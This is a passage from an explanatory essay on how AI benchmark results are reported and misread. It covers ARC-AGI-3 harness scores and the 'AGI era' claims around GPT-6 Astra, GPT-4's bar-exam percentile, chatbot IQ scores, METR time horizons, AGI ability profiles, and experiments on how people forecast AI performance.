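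A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching people on most levels and failing the rest. Someone who wants to know whether Astra gets stuck needs the results for each level.

There is a good case for each setup. The foundation's original policy was to report official scores without extra software, known as a harness, on the grounds that a general intelligence shouldn't need special help with a new task. It had seen that a harness could make scores misleading. With one that researchers had built for a few of the public games, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

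The provider adapter contains no strategies for the puzzles, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Turning them on raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The 99.9% score is probably the better measure of what Astra can do as people normally use it. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions.

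OpenAI's launch page listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard setup and Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. A footnote disclosed Astra's harness, but the two numbers still looked like a direct comparison. With both models on the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is also an enormous increase.

News coverage repeated the number more often than the footnote. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had given the 99.9% and 7.8% without the footnote. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave both of Astra's results after *Fortune* updated the story to clarify the test conditions, but listed 66% for the standard setup instead of the published 62.7%. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, warned on launch day that the comparison wasn't straightforward. His pre-launch figure was 98.6%,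 which matches the adapter result at maximum effort. OpenAI's page reports the best score at any effort setting, which was 99.9% at high effort.

### From "human parity" to "Welcome to the AGI era"

ARC Prize reported that Astra surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, using fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That figure must come from the adapter runs, since a model that beat the baseline on 96% of levels would score far above 62.7%. On OpenAI's page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Parity here means needing no more moves than the median successful player in a set of puzzle games. A headline that dropped "on the benchmark" would turn this into a claim about people and machines in general.

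At a press briefing on the same day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went much further. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web later wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score". The test has AGI in its name, which makes it easy to assume that Brockman based his claim on the score.

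Press accounts of the briefing don't support that. Forlini and Franzen both report an argument about computer use, which means operating ordinary software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Brockman said Astra could "zip through spreadsheets" and handle online forms and websites, often faster than any person. OpenAI had wanted to build such an agent since its early days. Brockman did post "arc-agi-3 is now saturated" that day, as Information Age reported, but that is a claim about the test, and a reasonable one for the adapter setup.

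Brockman also hedged. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him leaving the question to the reader and then adding, "I think we're there." The headline attributes the claim to him but omits that he let readers decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, posted simply that "AGI has arrived".

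Whether computer use supports the claim depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On a subset of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%. These are useful gains over another model, but to meet the charter's definition, Astra would have to outperform people in most kinds of paid work.

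OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is closer to this definition because it compares AI with professionals on tasks from many occupations. EconoTimes noted in October that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also treats the missing result as a reason to question what the launch proved. The missing score doesn't mean Astra did badly. But Brockman's remark was a judgement about where a fuzzy line falls, and OpenAI's published results didn't settle whether Astra had crossed it under OpenAI's own definition.

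### Whether passing the test shows AGI

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected within hours in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the ARC-AGI result "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI, despite the name of the test. He was pleased that Astra seemed to build symbolic models of the games, recording their rules in a compact shorthand, because he had long argued that AI systems would need to build such models. Nobody knew how robust this ability was. He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer and would struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. He described the whole post as very tentative.

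ARC Prize largely agreed with him on AGI. It said Astra represented meaningful progress towards generalisation, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence to call Astra AGI was lacking.

A low score on the test can show that a model lacks general intelligence, but a perfect score can't show that a model has it, because the test covers only some of what a general intelligence should be able to do. An eye test can likewise rule someone out as a pilot, but pilots need more than good eyesight. This can still look like a change of standard, because the foundation encouraged the simpler reading that a perfect score would prove AGI had arrived. When it published its human data, models were far behind, and it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It also chose the test's name, and it wrote that its official leaderboard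 was meant to help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence.

Results from the foundation's own competition support the same point. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, competitors build systems specifically for the puzzles and run them with limited computing power. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the provider adapter. Tufa Labs' system played a different set of hidden games, so its score doesn't show that it is better than Astra at these puzzles. Even if it were, it would be strange to call a purpose-built puzzle solver more generally intelligent than Astra, which is a candidate for AGI because of the range of other things it can do, including writing software and proving theorems.

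GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also show why a claim about a score should state the test setup. In two months OpenAI's best standard score rose by less than eight points, while the adapter score had almost no room left to rise. Someone who follows only one set of results would conclude either that the test is finished or that there is still a good way to go, depending on whether they follow the adapter or the standard results.

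Other critics focused on the term "AGI" rather than the test. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it. He was very confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. Such gaps would count against calling Astra AGI if the term means matching every human ability. They would matter much less under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, because few employers pay for things an eight-year-old can do.

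Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans Astra was supposed to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. On ARC-AGI-3, the comparison is with the median successful visitor to a testing centre, the tasks are unfamiliar puzzle games, and the model is run with or without preserved reasoning. The phrase "the AGI era" doesn't specify any of these. Altman himself had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

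Anyone who denies that Astra is AGI also needs a definition, preferably one chosen before the results come in. Marcus had criticized Huang for offering "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that independent experts keep moving the definition of AGI further out, and that some of the tasks in a bet Marcus made in 2024 look more like superintelligence than AGI.

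### Low scores that became headlines

People also read too much into low scores. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its best result for a leading model was 0.5%. The Decoder reported in its headline that every frontier model scored below 1% and that there was a $2 million prize for any AI that could match untrained humans. It warned in the article that people and machines weren't on the same scale, but someone who read only the headline could conclude that people get 100% where AI gets almost nothing.

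The low scores reflected a real weakness. Testers stop a model on any level once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline, so each level it completes earns at least about 4%. A model that scored 0.5% overall therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight. Preserved reasoning might have helped, but even tripling the score, as it nearly did for Sol, would have raised it to only 1.5%.

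Readers couldn't tell from the scores how long the weakness would last or how individual people would do. Within six months Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. A reader who took "below 1%" to mean that AI models can't learn unfamiliar games was roughly right in March but badly wrong by September. The right comparison for a single human player was never 100%, since most attempts at even the easier public games failed.

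The first scores were also less settled than they looked. The Decoder listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. In the foundation's April paper, Opus 4.6 was ahead, by 0.50% to 0.40%. The foundation had changed its scoring in between, and it may also have tested Opus 4.6 at a different effort setting. A headline that Google's model had beaten Anthropic's would have been out of date within a few weeks, while "below 1%" remained accurate because it didn't depend on such small differences.

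Headlines similarly described AI as "failing" Humanity's Last Exam. Unlike a school exam on material students have been taught, the test has no pass mark, and no single person could be expected to do well in all its subjects. Its makers had also rejected questions that models could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. By September 2026, OpenAI's launch page listed 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools such as web search.

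The headlines "AI fails humanity's exam" and "AI reaches PhD level" push readers toward opposite conclusions, but both mistakenly treat a score on a set of chosen questions as a grade for the whole model. A safer headline for a low score would name the task and the date, as in "AI models released by March 2026 can rarely solve these puzzle games."

### Patterns across headlines and launch pages

To show how journalists usually write about AI, researchers need to measure many texts in the same way, because two famous slogans aren't enough evidence. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) took this approach to measure how far texts describe technology as if it were human.

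Their measure hides the name of a system in a sentence and asks a language model which pronoun would fit the gap. In "The system ran on two processors", the natural replacement is "it". In "The system struggled to understand the joke", "he" or "she" becomes more plausible. The score is the logarithm of the probability of a human pronoun divided by the probability of a nonhuman one:

log (*P*<sub>human</sub> / *P*<sub>nonhuman</sub>).

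A score of 0 means a human pronoun and a nonhuman one are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. The team applied this measure to 15 years of research papers and to news articles about them. Human-like descriptions became more common in the papers over time and were most common in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the abstracts of the papers they were based on.

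This is consistent with scores being turned into everyday words, but the measure doesn't check whether a description is accurate. A headline that AI has "failed" an exam treats the model as a student just as much as a headline that it has "passed". Some of the difference between headlines and abstracts may also come from style rather than from any belief about machines. A headline needs a short subject and an active verb, and "AI learns to spot tumours" fits the space better than an account of a classifier's accuracy.

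Companies also influence coverage by choosing which scores to put first. The opening of OpenAI's page for Astra cites scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The tables further down include Humanity's Last Exam and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on both. OpenAI didn't hide these less flattering results, but a journalist on a deadline would probably start at the top. The headline of Campbell (2026), *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, repeats the page's biggest claim and attributes it to the company, which tells readers whose judgement it is but not whether the scores support it.

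The scores on a launch page can also change after journalists have copied them. *Fortune* compared archived copies of the Astra page and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI thought there was a more innocent explanation, since models and test settings often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure. That would help outsiders, who can't tell from the numbers alone why OpenAI made these revisions, two of which raised Anthropic's scores.

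None of this establishes what readers believed. Slogans such as "PhD-level" and "Welcome to the AGI era" attract attention because they are bold, and a collection of them leaves out the launches that journalists covered carefully. Counting human-like words in thousands of headlines avoids that problem but still measures only the writing. A reader may take "AGI has arrived" for advertising, as Siegler did, or may remember only "99.9%" from a careful article. To find out which happens more often, researchers have to ask readers what they concluded or test what those readers expect a model to do.

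## Comparisons with human exams, IQ scores and hours of work

Calling a model "PhD-level" compares it with people without giving a number. Other comparisons give a number, such as a percentile on a professional exam, an IQ, or the hours a person would need for the same task. These figures are easier to grasp than 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, because most people know what a good exam result or a working day is. Their meaning still depends on which people the model is compared with and on which tasks.

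### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for would-be lawyers in the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the score as 298 out of 400, about the 90th percentile. The older GPT-3.5 scored 213, about the 10th percentile.

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, and OpenAI didn't document which group it had used. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023), Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at MIT, tried to trace OpenAI's figure. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so the figure was most likely based on an unofficial chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they tend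 to score much lower than first-time takers. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. For the third row, Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve around their average of 287.6, and inferred the spread from pass rates. A standard deviation of about 34 points reproduces the 62nd percentile. On that curve, about 30% of first-timers score below 270, the usual pass mark. GPT-4 beat all of them, plus another 32% of first-timers, all of whom passed. Since 70% passed in total, GPT-4 beat 32 ÷ 70, or about 46%, of the people who went on to qualify.

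The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martínez as favouring a comparison with first-time test-takers, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. That seems right. The February group would make sense only for comparing GPT-4 with people resitting the exam.

The score was also uncertain. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, getting 75.6% correct against the original 75.7%. But the researchers who marked the essays had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. They also had independent lawyers mark blinded samples, and those marks were as high or higher. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-timers on the essay part. The original researchers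 rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% with a detailed prompt and worked examples. Those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

GPT-4 still passed, with 28 points to spare. But "top 10% on the bar exam" leads people to expect a better lawyer than nine out of ten. The exam covers general principles rather than any one state's law, and its multiple-choice questions don't resemble lawyers' daily work. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, called the performance "unquestionably impressive" but said a single pass gave little insight into how GPT-4 would handle real legal problems. The episode shows how percentiles can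 mislead, but it isn't a guide to what AI can do in law today, because much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

### What an IQ of 145 means for a chatbot

An IQ score is also a rank, though it doesn't look like one. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of people, and then set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Someone whose result is *z* standard deviations above the average for their age has an IQ of

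100 + 15*z*.

An IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people.

The website TrackingAI gives chatbots a public online test of logic and pattern puzzles from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society, and converts their results to IQ scores on the human scale. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 in 2025, averaged over seven runs. Another site, AI IQ, also places models on the human scale, and VentureBeat compared the two sites in May 2026.

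| Model | Site | IQ | People with at least that IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | TrackingAI | 136 | 1 in 120 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AI IQ | 131 | 1 in 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | TrackingAI | 141 | 1 in 320 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | TrackingAI | 145 | 1 in 740 |

Another report, *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro touches 150 on public IQ benchmark*, gave the same model's TrackingAI score as 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches. These differences would be enormous between people, but a few puzzles can produce them. Scores that high are also unreliable for people, because a sample of 2,000 would be expected to include only about one person with an IQ of 150 or above, too few to establish which test result should count as 150.

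The biggest variation comes from how testers present the puzzles. In TrackingAI's scores from mid-2025, o3 scored an IQ of 133 when the puzzles were given in words and 86 when they were given as pictures. Electronics360 (2025) interpreted the 133 as putting o3 "clearly in the genius category". On the same scale, 86 is lower than about four-fifths of people score. The people whose scores set the norms looked at pictures, so 86 is the closer comparison. But concluding that o3 reasoned worse than most adults would be as wrong as calling it a genius, because o3 was bad at seeing the puzzles.

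Before psychologists compare two groups with one test, they check for *measurement invariance*, which means that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Nobody can assume this for a chatbot and a person when rewording the puzzles changes the score by 47 points. A public test may also well be in a model's training data, and a psychologist would throw out the result of a person who had practised on the same puzzles. TrackingAI also runs an offline test, which should reduce that risk.

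### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the time horizons that Ho and colleagues compared with their own estimates. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks as quickly as they can, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

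The formula that METR (2026) uses implies that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and *β* is 1. The model should then complete half of the four-hour tasks, 80% of the one-hour tasks and 20% of the 16-hour tasks. For a 98% success rate, the formula gives a task length of only about five minutes, though METR's tests have too few tasks to measure such high reliability well.

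In January, METR (2026) published clarifications by one of the time horizon measure's main authors, who often sees it misread. A "four-hour time horizon" does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person up to four hours, or that a company could hand over half of everyone's day. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. On computer tasks that rely on vision, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, so a model with a four-hour horizon in software might manage only two and a half to six minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

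METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an experienced employee might finish a four-hour task in much less time. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

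A model with an even chance of success at a given task length may still always complete some tasks of about that length and always fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could safely delegate the tasks it always completes if they could recognise them, but the horizon doesn't show which tasks those are.

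The estimates are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to over 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the others (METR, 2026).

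Multiplying the length of a task by ten doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A headline about a tenfold rise in a model's time horizon could describe a small improvement or a large one.

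METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled in a year.

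A working week in software is a remarkable result, but Faisal's headline leaves out the success rate and the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the same update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

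### Profiles of abilities

Percentiles, IQ scores and time horizons each summarize a model's performance in a single number, which can hide a severe weakness. Two projects from 2025 instead rate AI separately on each of a set of human abilities.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory places a general factor above broad abilities, which divide into narrower ones. The AGI score gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs two each, and planning and adaptation one each. Assessors give the model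 tasks adapted from human tests, such as sorting cards by a rule it has to work out from feedback.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but four points out of ten for vision and none for storing new long-term memories. The memory score means, for instance, that it couldn't learn someone's preferences one day and reliably apply them the next.

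GPT-5's score of 57% is a weighted sum of points for ten abilities. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 beats 57% of people or is 57% as intelligent as a person. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a system with no lasting memory still score well. Such a system could get 90% with perfect marks for the other nine abilities. If memory storage counted for 20% and the others shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 51%. Each ability also has a maximum score, so GPT-6 Astra, which helped prove a new result about prime numbers, couldn't get more than GPT-5's ten points for mathematics.

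An advantage of the ceiling is that a model can't make up for poor memory with excellent mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits the approach with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so nobody can narrow the list to suit a particular system. But it finds the definition unclear on whether a model may wait for instructions or must act on its own initiative.

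The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, rates AI on nine scales with five levels each. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how 30 experts built the scales and 25 others reviewed them. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The experts used benchmark results and competitions where they could, and their own judgement where no good tests existed, as with creativity and social interaction.

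| | OECD indicators | Hendrycks and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | The best AI of any kind for each ability | One model |
| Abilities | Nine, including handling objects and robotics | Ten, with no physical skills |
| Human reference | Varies between average and expert | A well-educated adult |
| From tests to rating | Experts choose the highest level AI reaches reliably | Assessors award points and add them up |
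| Result | Levels 2 and 3 (November 2024) | 57% for GPT-5 (2025) |

The nine OECD levels draw on different AI systems, so they don't describe ChatGPT or any other single system. AI's level 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts typical language models at level 2. In problem solving, older rule-based programs reached level 2 and language models only level 1, according to OECD's *From PISA to AI*.

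The experts put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it couldn't yet do at the upper ones. Ratings of 2 and 3 therefore partly reflect how they built the scales, and Level 3 doesn't mean three-fifths of human ability. The ratings are also two years old, and the problem-solving level in particular is a poor guide to models that now do research mathematics. The OECD said it would need to rate newer reasoning models separately.

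The levels are most useful for comparing AI with the demands of particular jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, subtracts AI's levels from the levels that occupations require. The gap is smallest in office and administrative work and larger in jobs that depend on judgement and dealing with people. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD doesn't offer the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on cost, regulation and employers' decisions.

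### Whether a human test works on a machine

An exam can be short because it doesn't have to test everything. A bar exam doesn't need to check whether candidates can remember yesterday's conversation or notice that a client is upset, since nearly all of them can. It tests what varies among candidates, and employers take the rest for granted, which they can't do with a machine. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, and neither an IQ test nor a bar exam would have revealed that.

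People make similar assumptions about expert knowledge. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) cites a question from that exam that asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. A person who can do this has almost certainly studied Semitic languages for years, and can probably also judge whether an inscription is a forgery or teach a class on the subject. A model that translates the script correctly may or may not be able to do those things.

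GPT-4's other exam results show how uneven such skills can be. OpenAI placed the model in the top 10% on the bar exam, but it was between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature and below the 5th in competitive programming. It scored 60 out of 150 on a mathematics competition for older school students, but only 30 out of 150 on one for younger students. A law graduate with a top bar result would very rarely be worse than most 17-year-olds at writing about literature.

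By this argument, an exam pass isn't enough to show that a model has the skills that go with a pass in people, but the exam could still be useful for machines. Whether an exam predicts anything about AI models can be tested, and more easily than for people. A law firm relies on exams because it can't have 50 applicants each handle the same 200 old cases before it hires one. It can have ten models do so in an afternoon, then check whether those with better bar scores also drafted better memos, just as the insurance company could check a benchmark against its claims files. There is some reason to expect that the higher scorers would do better. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of the exams, and people preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time in OpenAI's comparison on 5,214 user prompts. But two models are far too few to establish a correlation.

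A direct trial can also show the limits of a high general score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index. An employer who had relied on the index would have picked the leading models but might have expected too much of them. The result applies to Epoch's tasks and standard, and a company with more routine tasks might find the same models good enough. Work that falls short of an employee's can also still save an employee hours.

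## Experiments and surveys on what people conclude from AI performance

An employer who picks a model by its benchmark score is predicting how it will do at other things. Researchers can test such predictions by showing people what a model got right or wrong, asking what else it will get right, and comparing their predictions with the model's actual answers. In experiments since 2023, people have predicted an AI's successes in much the same way as they predict a person's. How badly this misleads them depends on the AI and the task.

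### Forecasting ChatGPT's marks in school mathematics

In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schoolchildren, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. An average of about 41 adults, recruited online, answered each question, and the economists measured its difficulty by the share who got it wrong. They also put each question once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

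ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, while people averaged 67%. It missed about a fifth of the questions that nearly everyone got right and about a fifth of those that most people got wrong, so how hard a question was for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would miss it. Memorised answers probably don't explain this, since many of the questions weren't available online.

Next, 222 new participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had answered a question correctly, and another 911 did the same for ChatGPT. Neither group knew about the other. All participants first tried ten questions themselves to get a feel for the difficulty, and they earned more money for accurate forecasts.

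On average, participants gave a person a 64% chance of answering correctly and ChatGPT an 80% chance, both close to the true figures. But they were wrong about which questions ChatGPT would miss. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, although its success rate hardly changed. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who failed a question, participants lowered their forecast by about three points for ChatGPT and nearly seven for a person.

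In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux calculated that these forecasts explained 39% of the variation in people's results but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had only one attempt at each question, so its results depended partly on luck, which no forecaster could have predicted. Even so, a forecast of 82% for every question would probably have been more accurate than the participants' forecasts.

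That first version called this reliance on human difficulty *performance anthropomorphism*, and the 2025 version calls it "human projection". Dreyfuss and Raux write it as

perceived AI difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × actual AI difficulty,

where *λ* is the degree of projection. If *λ* is 1, the forecaster assumes that an AI struggles with exactly what people struggle with. If it is 0, the forecaster sees the AI's real pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

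Judging a model by what people find difficult is reasonable, because most users know little about how language models work and their experience of other people is the best guide they have. Although this approach failed on the school questions, it works for some other tasks. METR's time horizons depend on the fact that models fail more often at software tasks that take people longer, so someone who judged those tasks by human difficulty would predict the results fairly well.

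Participants relied on difficulty less when they judged ChatGPT than when they judged a person. They may have partly recognised the problem, or they may have seen ChatGPT as a very good mathematician, who finds the same things hard but fails less often. Consistent with the second explanation, the most optimistic tenth of those judging people lowered their forecasts at almost the same rate as the ChatGPT group as difficulty rose.

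### How much one right answer should change a forecast

A single impressive answer can change what people expect on other tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with their *ability model*, which gives each person or AI one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty, as the item response curves behind linked scales do. The model also assumes that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

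Suppose a new colleague is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong colleague solves 60% of hard problems and 95% of easy ones, while a weak colleague solves 10% and 70%. Before you see any of the colleague's work, the correct estimate of their chance of solving an easy problem is 82.5%, halfway between 95% and 70%.

The colleague then solves a hard problem. Strong colleagues do this six times as often as weak ones, so the chance that this one is strong rises from 50% to

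0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 86%.

The forecast for an easy problem becomes 0.86 × 95% + 0.14 × 70%, or about 91%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| What you have seen | Chance the colleague is strong | Forecast for an easy problem | Forecast for a hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 82.5% | 35% |
| Success on a hard problem | 86% | 91% | 53% |
| Success on an easy problem | 58% | 84% | 39% |
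| Failure on a hard problem | 31% | 78% | 25% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 14% | 74% | 17% |

Weak colleagues fail easy problems six times as often as strong colleagues do. Failing an easy problem is therefore as informative about a colleague's ability as solving a hard one, which is why one such failure can ruin a reputation.

This reasoning is sound for a colleague, but it fails for an AI when whatever helps it with hard problems doesn't also help with easy ones. An AI's success may be unrelated to how hard people find a problem, as ChatGPT's was on the school questions. If such an AI is equally likely to solve 90% or 75% of all problems, the starting forecast is again 82.5%. Solving a hard problem should raise the forecast for an easy one only to about 83%. Failing an easy problem should lower the forecast to 79%, compared with 74% for the colleague. If the AI had memorised the answer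 to the hard problem, its success should hardly change the forecast.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people update in this way. Participants made a forecast for one hard question, saw how ChatGPT or a person had done on a different question from either the easiest or the hardest tenth, and then revised their forecast. The results imply that forecasts rose by about 13 points more when ChatGPT succeeded on a question that 87% of people fail than when it succeeded on one that 7% fail. After a failure, forecasts fell by about five points more if the question was easy. For human test-takers, the difference was about 16 points after a success and 11 after a failure. People treated ChatGPT's successes on hard questions much as they treated a person's, but were somewhat more forgiving of its failures on easy ones.

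Raux summarized the result in an interview for MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), saying that people overreact when AI succeeds at hard tasks and when it makes mistakes on easy ones. GPT-5 did both, earning high science scores but miscounting the letters in "blueberry".

### Giving an AI all of the work or none of it

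People who believe in a single level of ability expect an AI that beats a person at hard tasks to beat that person at easy ones too. A manager who thinks this way will give the AI both kinds of work or neither. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a firm with this belief never settles on using the AI for only one kind, even when that would be most profitable.

In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI. After each decision they learned whether their choice had succeeded.

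| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
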